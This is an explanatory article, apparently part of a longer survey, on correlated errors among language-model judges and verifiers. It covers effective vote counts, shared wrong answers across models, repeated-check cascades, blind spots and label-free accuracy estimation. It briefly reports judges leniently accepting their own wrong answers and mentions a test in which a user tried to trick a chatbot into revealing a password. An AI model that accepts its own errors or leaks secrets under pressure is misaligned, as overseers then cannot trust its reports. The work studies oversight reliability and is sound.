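For a panel of k judges, the average φ over all pairs can be converted into a number of independent judges. Score each judge 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and suppose that all the scores have the same variance v and every pair has the same correlation φ. The variance of the panel's average score is then (v / k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ]. An average over n independent judges has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives

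effective number of votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

For nine judges with φ = 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2. Five judges would already give 1.95. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise it above 1 / φ, or about 2.6.

The formula describes how much noise remains in the panel's average, but not how often every judge fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this rate cannot be worked out from pairwise correlations. For example, if three judges are each wrong on half the items and every pair has a φ of zero, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the items or on none. In Chen's data, 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

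### Nine judges worth about two

The φ of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026). The panel had nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli used the majority label as the reference. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among those with low, medium and high disagreement between the human labellers.

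To find out how well independent judges would do, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another at each of the three levels of disagreement. Kohli then simulated the nine votes, drawing each one independently at those rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
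| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9% of their unanimous verdicts.

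Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten difficulty levels instead of three. But these levels measure how much people disagreed about an item, so they miss items that are easy for people but hard for every model. Difficulty for models could therefore explain more of the shortfall.

More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among judges, lowered it to 70.7%. Dawid–Skene did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting. Weights based on the correlations themselves closed 21% of the gap on a fourth dataset, RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

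Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the effective number of votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Pairs of judges from different developers were only slightly less correlated than pairs from the same developer, with an average φ of about 0.39 compared with 0.44, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers.

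The study's main weakness is its labels. If 50 of 100 people choose "contradiction" and 45 choose "neutral", nine judges that all answer "neutral" are counted as making nine shared errors, though their reading may be reasonable. But contested labels probably don't explain most of the result. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, whose labels are fixed in advance.

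It is less clear how far the result applies to current judges and harder tasks. The panel's models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tasks involved checking a proof or a long solution. *SynthAVE* (2026), a July study of product labelling for online shops, found a similar correlation, though. Its 21 judge configurations had an average φ of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

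That panel beat each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is small. Kohli's panel, however, lost to its best judge on SNLI and AlphaNLI. A majority vote tends to help when the judges are about equally good, but it can outvote a judge that is much better than the rest. Using the best judge alone still requires labels to identify it.

### The same wrong answers across hundreds of models

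The largest study of shared errors is about models answering questions, not judging answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published results for 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

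More accurate models agreed more in their errors. On HELM, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was about 13.5 points higher. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, compared with nearly 7 for a shared company and 8 for a shared base architecture.

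More capable models may make more similar mistakes because training methods and data are converging. Another possible explanation is that, as models improve, the questions they still miss are increasingly those with a tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. The comparison with random choice cannot distinguish between these explanations. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose, but their similarity measure, CAPA, has the same limitation.

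Newer models still share many of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

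Some of these shared failures were caused by problems with the test. All the models missed the same five questions, and the likely causes included an ambiguous question, a contested legal doctrine and a document that the models never received. Manrique and colleagues also report that the strongest models cluster tightly regardless of developer. But they grouped the models by raw agreement, which would put accurate models together even if their errors were independent.

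### Judges and the models they resemble

A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own will accept a wrong answer if it made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Because of shared mistakes, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. The overestimate was largest for models from the judge's own company. Models stronger than the judge got scores that were too low.

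Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer MMLU-Pro questions in free text, then had nine judges mark each answer right or wrong without a key. They used a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

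Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. But CAPA is high when two models make the same mistakes, and a judge that makes the same mistakes as the generator would approve its wrong answers whatever their style. The experiment therefore does not show that judges favour a familiar style.

### Accepting one's own errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, come closer to separating these explanations. They tested six small open models that can read images, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model then checked its own answers in a fresh conversation, and on average the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones.

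A judge that accepts nearly everything would produce the same figure without favouring itself. So the researchers had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, with the source hidden, which gave 122,364 verdicts. They fitted a statistical model that allowed for some judges being more lenient overall and some generators making more persuasive errors. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. If a judge accepts half of the comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.3 means it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.5 means about 90%.

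The judges also favoured their own right answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer if it was their own, and about 18 points more likely to accept a wrong one. On average, the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers (95% interval 2 to 12), but this difference varied widely between the models, and two of the six had a stronger preference for their own right answers.

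Much of this leniency could come from the model making the same mistake twice. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Most of the error therefore remains even when the model cannot be influenced by seeing the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, suggest a separate effect, since models became more confident in an answer merely because it appeared as their own earlier reply.

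The 71% may not be typical of judges in general. The models were small, and in a side comparison their rate of accepting wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. The cross-generator design is more useful than the 71% figure, and it could be repeated with larger models and other tasks.

### When a second model's review helps

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) is more favourable to using a different model. In this study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them in fresh sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. An error counted as found if either of two reviews caught it.

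| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| One by Claude Opus 4.6, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4, leaving out one piece with a failed review | 76 of 145 (52%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two reviews by Claude, the model that wrote the pieces. It also beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by about 4 points on the same 29 pieces, but that difference was not statistically significant. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model.

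The two models still tended to miss the same errors. Of the 150 planted errors, 65 were missed by both models, compared with about 54 expected for independent reviewers with the same detection rates. The correlation (φ) is about 0.31.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table. The three rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the mixed pair in the table used the round that found 56. A program matched findings to planted errors partly by keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The descriptions of the planted errors were in Korean, but many of the Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some matches.

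Song's result is compatible with Kohli's because the two studies combine judges differently. Kohli's majority vote succeeds only if most of the panel is right, while Song's rule needs just one reviewer to notice the error. Song's rule makes it easier to benefit from a reviewer with different strengths, but it also adds up everyone's false alarms. For each of the two reviewers, about 70% of findings matched no planted error, although some of these may have been real defects already present.

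The second reviewer also has to be accurate enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest of the three outside reviewers, and its findings overlapped least with Claude's. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct, was no better than Claude's when Claude reviewed its own work.

The formula for joint acceptance shows that choosing a less similar partner for a judge may barely reduce the share of wrong answers they both accept if the new partner makes more errors. If two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their φ is 0.5, they will both accept the same wrong answer 12% of the time. Replacing one with a less similar judge might lower φ to 0.3, but if the new judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, the joint rate only falls to 11.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they trained probes on the activations of 15 open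 models to tell true claims from false ones. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average φ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

Developer names are therefore a crude guide to choosing a second judge. Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors from how models write. They used file compression to measure how much two models' responses to the same prompts had in common, after removing the effects of length and character frequencies. Among 38 models, pairs whose responses had less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the association was modest (an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning). Five-model panels chosen using this measure gave about a tenth fewer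 wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable panels. The method needs no labelled answers, but Tieman and Markou tested it on models answering questions, not on judges.

Giving the judge a different task can help even when the model stays the same. Jin and colleagues had the model solve each medical question again, then used any disagreement between its new answer and the original to write a narrower question about the image, such as which side a finding is on. The model answered that question without seeing either earlier answer, and the original was accepted only if the observation supported it. Average false acceptance fell to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, so much of the improvement was offset by rejecting more right answers.

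## What repeated or unanimous approval is worth

A cheaper way to handle an unreliable judge is to run it several times on the same answer and accept the answer only if every run approves. The argument for this assumes that each run approves a wrong answer with some probability α and that the runs are independent. All k runs then approve a wrong answer with probability α^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows.

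In the running example α is 20%, so three checks would all approve 0.8% of the wrong answers, and five would all approve 0.03%. A right answer would pass all five checks 77% of the time (0.95^5). Of the 600 right and 400 wrong answers, about 464 right and 0.13 wrong would remain. One in 3,600 approved answers would be wrong, compared with one in eight after a single check.

### Two methods that use the argument

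Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had far more mathematical reasoning to grade than people could read, so they used an 8-billion-parameter judge to check each solution three times. Their strictest scoring rule required all three approvals. They justify this rule by noting that if one check has a false acceptance rate of p, requiring n independent checks to approve lowers the rate to p^n, but they do not test whether the checks are independent. They also report results for a majority vote and for approval by any one check, so their conclusions don't rest on the strict rule alone.

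*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) has several copies of a judge vote on each response. If too few approve, the generator writes a new response and the copies vote again. In one test, a user pressed GPT-4o-mini to change its answer to a mathematics problem. In the other, a user tried to trick a GPT-3.5 customer-service bot into revealing a password.

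Watts and Sokol predicted the failure rate, meaning the share of approved responses that are bad, in two ways. The simple estimate uses one approval rate for all bad responses, while the other uses a separate rate for each response in a sample.

| | Mathematics | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses before checking | 62% | 22% |
| Average approval rate of bad responses | 21% | 18% |
| Average approval rate of good responses | 73% | 95% |
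| Predicted failure rate, same chance for all | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted failure rate, separate rates | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Observed failure rate in 1,000 approvals | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Cost of a one-in-a-trillion failure rate, same chance for all | 50× | 41× |
| Cost of a one-in-a-trillion failure rate, separate rates | 109× | 160× |

The costs are multiples of the cost of one unchecked response. The predicted and observed failure rates are for six checkers. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its formulas reproduce the simple predictions only with a threshold of three.

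Both estimates were reasonably accurate, although in the password test the simple one fell just below the 95% interval for the observed rate (2.3% to 4.5%). But a failure rate of a few percent is far higher than one in a trillion. The estimates come from 50 to 100 sampled responses per task, which would probably not include a bad response that the generator writes once in a thousand attempts. If the checkers always approved that response, adding more of them could not bring the failure rate below one in a thousand.

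Watts and Sokol prove that failures can decline exponentially as spending rises, but only if the response with the highest approval rate is good. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible responses is enormous. If the most-approved response is bad, requiring unanimity from more checkers makes the system more likely to return it.

### Why the average rate misleads

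Repeated runs of a judge can be independent on a given wrong answer. If the judge accepts that answer with probability α and each run uses fresh randomness, the chance that k runs all accept it is α^k.

The chance α that a wrong answer passes one check varies, because some wrong answers are more persuasive than others. The share of wrong answers that pass k independent checks is the average of α^k. Raising the judge's average false acceptance rate to the power k underestimates this share when k is above one, unless every wrong answer has the same α.

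The table shows, for three cases, how many of the 400 wrong answers in the running example would pass every check. The judge's false acceptance rate is 20% in each. The middle case is the earlier mix of 300 plain errors, accepted 10% of the time, and 100 subtle ones, accepted 50% of the time.

| Checks | α = 20% for every answer | Plain and subtle errors | Same 80 answers accepted every time |
|---|---|---|---|
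| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 16 | 28 | 80 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 3.1 | 80 |

For two checks, the gap has a simple formula. The variance of α is the average squared distance from its mean, which equals the average of α² minus the square of the mean. Rearranging gives

share of wrong answers accepted twice = (mean of α)² + variance of α.

In the middle case, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.03. The share accepted twice is the mean squared plus the variance, 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, or 28 answers. Dividing the variance by mean × (1 − mean) gives a correlation φ of 0.19 between the two verdicts, the same as for two judges with these rates.

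Later checks catch a smaller share of errors because the errors that remain are harder to detect. In the middle case, the first check leaves 30 plain errors and 50 subtle ones, and the second check accepts 35% of these. The third accepts 46% of those left, and the rate keeps rising toward 50%.

The simple formula is therefore reasonable when a judge's misses are lapses that could happen on any answer, such as misreading a line. It is unreliable when the judge misses errors because particular wrong answers are convincing, and the evidence on shared errors suggests this is often the cause.

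### Programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the output most of the programs agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models make them cheap to write.

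Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separately written programs might fail together. They considered a large population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the share whose program would fail on input x. If two randomly chosen programmers work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, the probability of a joint failure is again the squared mean of θ plus its variance. A program here corresponds to a check, and an input to a wrong answer.

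They proved that the programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. They compared this to tossing two coins under conditions that vary. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under the other 60%. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected from independent tosses.

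The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%, over a hundred times as many. Almost all the failures occur on a few difficult inputs, so if one program fails, the other fails 64% of the time.

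Adding programs can still help. For one plausible pattern of failures, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently. In other examples, the failure rate levelled off or rose after a certain number of programs, because the vote kept failing on inputs that most programmers handled incorrectly.

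In the best-known experiment, published a year later as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. They told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

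Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same subtle mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

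The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to others. Redundancy still helped on average. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

Programs written by different methods may do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. The same is true of judges. Suppose a second judge accepts 10% of the subtle errors in the running example and 23.3% of the plain ones. Its overall false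 acceptance rate is still 20%, but it and the original judge would both accept only 12 of the 400 wrong answers, compared with 16 if their errors were independent and 28 for two runs of the original judge.

### How quickly wrong answers disappear

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, applied this idea to answers that must pass a series of checks. Han's theory, published in July, treats α as a number that varies between wrong answers according to some distribution. If the judge never rejects a right answer, and p is the share of answers that are right, then after k checks

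wrong share of approvals = (1 − p) × m_k / [p + (1 − p) × m_k],

where m_k is the average of α^k over the wrong answers.

To get exact numbers, Han uses the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean is a / (a + b), and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 1 / (a + b + 1). The average of α^k is a product with one factor for each check:

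m_k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

In the main example, half the answers are right, the mean false acceptance rate is 0.3, and the correlation is 0.3, which gives a = 0.7 and b ≈ 1.63. The first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers, the second accepts 51% of the wrong answers that passed the first, and the fifth accepts 74% of those that passed the first four.

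| Checks passed | Wrong share if checks are independent | Wrong share with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Of the answers that pass five checks, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. Reaching 0.24% would take about 37 checks.

The two columns fall at very different speeds. Under independence, each extra check cuts the number of surviving wrong answers to 30% of what it was. With a beta distribution, the number eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b), so in this example the number of checks must double for roughly the same cut. A smaller b makes the decline slower because more wrong answers have an α close to 1.

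### Blind spots and harmful checks

Even this slow decline assumes that every wrong answer will eventually fail a check. If the judge has a blind spot, meaning a class of wrong answers that it accepts every time, no number of checks will remove them. Let w be the share of wrong answers in the blind spot. Then m_k can never fall below w, and if the judge accepts every right answer, the wrong share of approvals can never fall below

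(1 − p) × w / [p + (1 − p) × w].

Han calls the matching limit on reliability a blind-spot ceiling. If half the answers are right and 10% of the wrong ones are in the blind spot, at least 9% of approvals will be wrong however many times the judge runs.

Real judges also reject some right answers, so extra checks can make matters worse. Suppose 20 of the 400 wrong answers in the running example are in a blind spot, and the judge accepts each of the other 380 about 16% of the time, which keeps its overall acceptance rate for wrong answers at 20%. It accepts each right answer 95% of the time.

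| Checks | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570 | 80 | 12% |
| 3 | 514 | 21 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 464 | 20 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 359 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 215 | 20 | 8.5% |

The first few checks remove nearly all the wrong answers outside the blind spot. After that, further checks remove only right answers.

The same thing can happen without a perfect blind spot, if the judge is more likely to reject some right answers than others. In another of Han's examples, the wrong answers are as before, but the judge accepts right answers only 67% of the time on average, with the rate varying from answer to answer (a = 8, b = 4). The share of approvals that are right rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after 20. Only about 1% of the right answers pass all 20 checks, along with 0.6% of the wrong ones.

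Another check helps only if the right answers that have survived so far are more likely to pass it than the surviving wrong answers. In this example the judge eventually finds fault with almost every right answer, while a few wrong answers pass nearly every time. For beta distributions, the turning point is

(a_w × b_r − a_r × b_w) / (b_w − b_r),

where w marks the parameters for wrong answers and r those for right ones. Here it comes to about 4.3, so the fifth check is the last one that helps.

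False rejections can lower accuracy even if the system keeps generating answers until one passes, although Han suggests that they only require extra attempts. The returned answer is a random draw from the approved ones, so its chance of being wrong is the share of approved answers that are wrong. When the judge rejects a right answer, it may approve a later wrong one instead.

The system may also need many attempts to return one answer. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that the average number of attempts is one divided by the share of answers that pass every check. In Han's example with 20 checks, the system generates about 120 answers for each one it returns. Stopping at the first rejection reduces the number of checks but not the number of answers generated.

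### Measuring what k approvals are worth

Running the judge twice on each of a set of known wrong answers is enough to estimate the correlation. If it accepts 20% of the 400 wrong answers on a single run and 7% on both runs, the formula for φ gives a correlation of 0.19.

With more runs per answer, the researcher can estimate the pass rate for any number of checks up to the number of runs. If the judge accepts a wrong answer in four runs out of five, then 4 of the 10 possible sets of three runs are unanimous approvals, so that answer's estimated chance of passing three checks is 0.4. Averaging these estimates over all the wrong answers gives an unbiased estimate of the pass rate. Estimating the pass rate for more checks than there were runs requires assuming a distribution for α, such as the beta.

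Blind spots, the wrong answers that a judge always accepts, are much harder to measure, because a few runs can't distinguish them from wrong answers that it accepts 97% of the time. Han simulated both cases, with 10% of the wrong answers in the suspect group. The results were nearly identical with five runs per answer, and it took 50 runs to tell them apart clearly. The difference matters because reliability can approach 100% if the judge accepts the suspect answers 97% of the time, but can never exceed 91% if it always accepts them. Fitting a beta distribution would not help, since it always predicts that enough runs will eliminate every wrong answer.

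A right answer that the reference key wrongly marks as wrong will pass almost every check, so it looks just like a wrong answer that the judge consistently fails to catch. Experts should therefore recheck the labels of any "wrong" answers that the judge accepts every time.

All of Han's tests used simulated data. In one, a model fitted to eight verdicts per answer predicted 95.4% reliability after five checks; the true figure was 95.3%. This shows that the method can recover a pattern built into the data, but not that real judges follow a beta distribution. The closest evidence from real judges is Kohli's nine-judge panel, whose unanimous verdicts were wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges had erred independently.

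The theory also treats checks as interchangeable, with one α for each wrong answer. This suits repeated runs of the same judge, but different judges can miss different errors, which a single number can't represent. Han sensibly recommends spending money on different kinds of check once the correlation is high, but the theory can't predict how much a particular new judge would help.

Anyone who has already chosen a procedure can avoid these assumptions by running all k checks as one judge on labelled wrong answers and counting how many pass. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* takes a similar approach in a version of its cost formulas that does not require independent checks. But a good procedure passes very few wrong answers. In the case with plain and subtle errors, only about 13 of 400 would pass three checks, so the estimate would be imprecise even with several hundred labels.

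## Estimating error rates without reference labels

The methods described so far all need reference labels. Statisticians have long tried to do without them by estimating each judge's accuracy from how often several judges agree. Accurate judges agree because they are usually right, while a judge that guesses agrees with the others only by chance. The method works if the judges are conditionally independent, but judges that share errors can also agree because they are wrong together.

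### Three independent judges

In the simplest case, each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Two judges with accuracies q₁ and q₂ agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, so if their errors are independent,

agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

This rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1).

Call the left side x₁₂. Three judges give three such equations, and combining them isolates one judge:

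(2q₁ − 1)² = x₁₂ × x₁₃ / x₂₃.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The three x values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2q₁ − 1)² is 0.64 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. The square root could also be negative, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. The verdicts fit both solutions equally well, so the analyst has to assume that most of the judges do better than chance.

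Real judges usually have different error rates on right and wrong answers, so three judges have six unknown error rates. The base rate p is a seventh unknown. The judges' verdicts on an answer can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for independent judges, the equations relating these numbers to the unknowns have exactly two solutions, the true one and one that swaps the labels "right" and "wrong".

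Most of the information still comes from pairwise agreement. The covariance of two judges' verdicts is the share of answers that both accept minus the product of their approval shares. If the judges err independently, it equals p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂, where J is Youden's J. Combining the three covariances as before gives each judge's J multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). If the base rate p is known, these values and the approval shares determine all the error rates. If not, the share of answers that all three judges accept provides the missing equation.

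### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate errors in patient records when nobody knew the true response. Applied to judges, their method has four steps:

1. Give each answer a starting probability of being right, such as the share of judges that accepted it.
2. Use these probabilities as provisional labels to estimate the base rate and each judge's error rates. An answer with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a right answer and 0.3 of a wrong one.
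3. Use the estimated rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each answer is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose step 2 gives three judges the error rates of the running example and a base rate of 60%. If two judges accept an answer and one rejects it, the odds that it is right are

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.95 / 0.20)² × (0.05 / 0.80) = 2.1,

or a probability of 68%. If all three accept it, the probability is 99.4%. Multiplying the judges' ratios together is correct only if they are conditionally independent.

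The procedure can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution. It also can't distinguish the true solution from its mirror image. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) picks whichever of the two agrees more with the majority vote, which fails if the majority is usually wrong. On a real panel, Kohli found at best a small gain over majority voting.

### Spectral methods and groups of judges

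*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) presents a method that needs no starting guess. It puts the covariances of all pairs of judges in a matrix. Under conditional independence, each off-diagonal entry equals v_i × v_j, where v_i = J_i × √(p(1 − p)). All the v values can then be estimated together from every pair with standard linear algebra. The method is called spectral because it uses the matrix's eigenvectors.

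For three independent judges with the rates of the running example, every pairwise covariance is 0.135, so v is 0.367 for each judge. The three-way covariance, the average product of the three verdicts' deviations from their means, is −0.020. Dividing it by v³ gives

(1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)) = −0.41,

which yields p = 0.6. Then J = 0.367 / √0.24 = 0.75, and the false acceptance rate is the approval share minus p × J, or 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. With n unlabelled answers, the error in the estimated base rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as with labels. But the proof requires the judges to be conditionally independent in threes, and more than half of them to be better than chance.

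*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) relaxed the independence assumption by sorting judges into groups. Each group has a hidden source, and its judges' verdicts are noisy copies of that source. The sources must be conditionally independent, but judges in the same group can share errors.

The covariances can reveal the groups. For four judges from four different groups, c₁₂ × c₃₄ equals c₁₄ × c₃₂, because both products are v₁v₂v₃v₄. If judges 1 and 2 share a source, the equality usually fails. The method adds up these discrepancies for each pair of judges and groups together judges whose pairs have large totals. On data from a competition to detect DNA mutations, it found strong dependencies without using the labels.

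However, the equality also holds for every set of four judges if all the judges share a single source, because their covariances then have the same form as those of independent judges, with the source in place of the truth.

### How a shared blind spot hides errors

Suppose three judges grade the 1,000 answers of the running example, and 80 of the 400 wrong answers are as convincing to them as right ones. Each judge accepts 95% of the right answers, 95% of these 80 wrong answers and 1.25% of the other 320. Each judge therefore accepts 76 + 4 = 80 wrong answers, the usual 20% of the 400. Apart from the shared blind spot, the judges err independently.

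The verdicts now separate the answers into 680 convincing and 320 unconvincing ones. Dawid and Skene's method and the spectral method would both treat the convincing answers as right.

| | Truth | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 60% | 68% |
| Share of right answers accepted | 95% | 95% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 1.25% |
| Wrong share of one judge's approvals | 12% | 0.6% |

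The estimate fits the expected verdicts perfectly, so neither a test of fit nor more answers would show that it is wrong. Adding judges that miss the same errors would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues proposed a check for correlated errors that uses four judges. They conjectured that if all four possible trios give the same estimates, the judges' errors must be uncorrelated. The blind-spot example is a counterexample. With a fourth judge of the same kind, every trio would give a base rate of 68%, even though the judges share most of their false acceptances. Disagreement between trios can still reveal correlated errors.

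The same problem appears in data from other fields. Statisticians call models such as Dawid and Skene's latent class models, because the true label is an unobserved (latent) class. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses three hearing tests given to 666 people. A latent class model estimated the tests' false positive rates at 13%, 13% and 31%, but comparison with a reliable reference test gave 40%, 36% and 54%.

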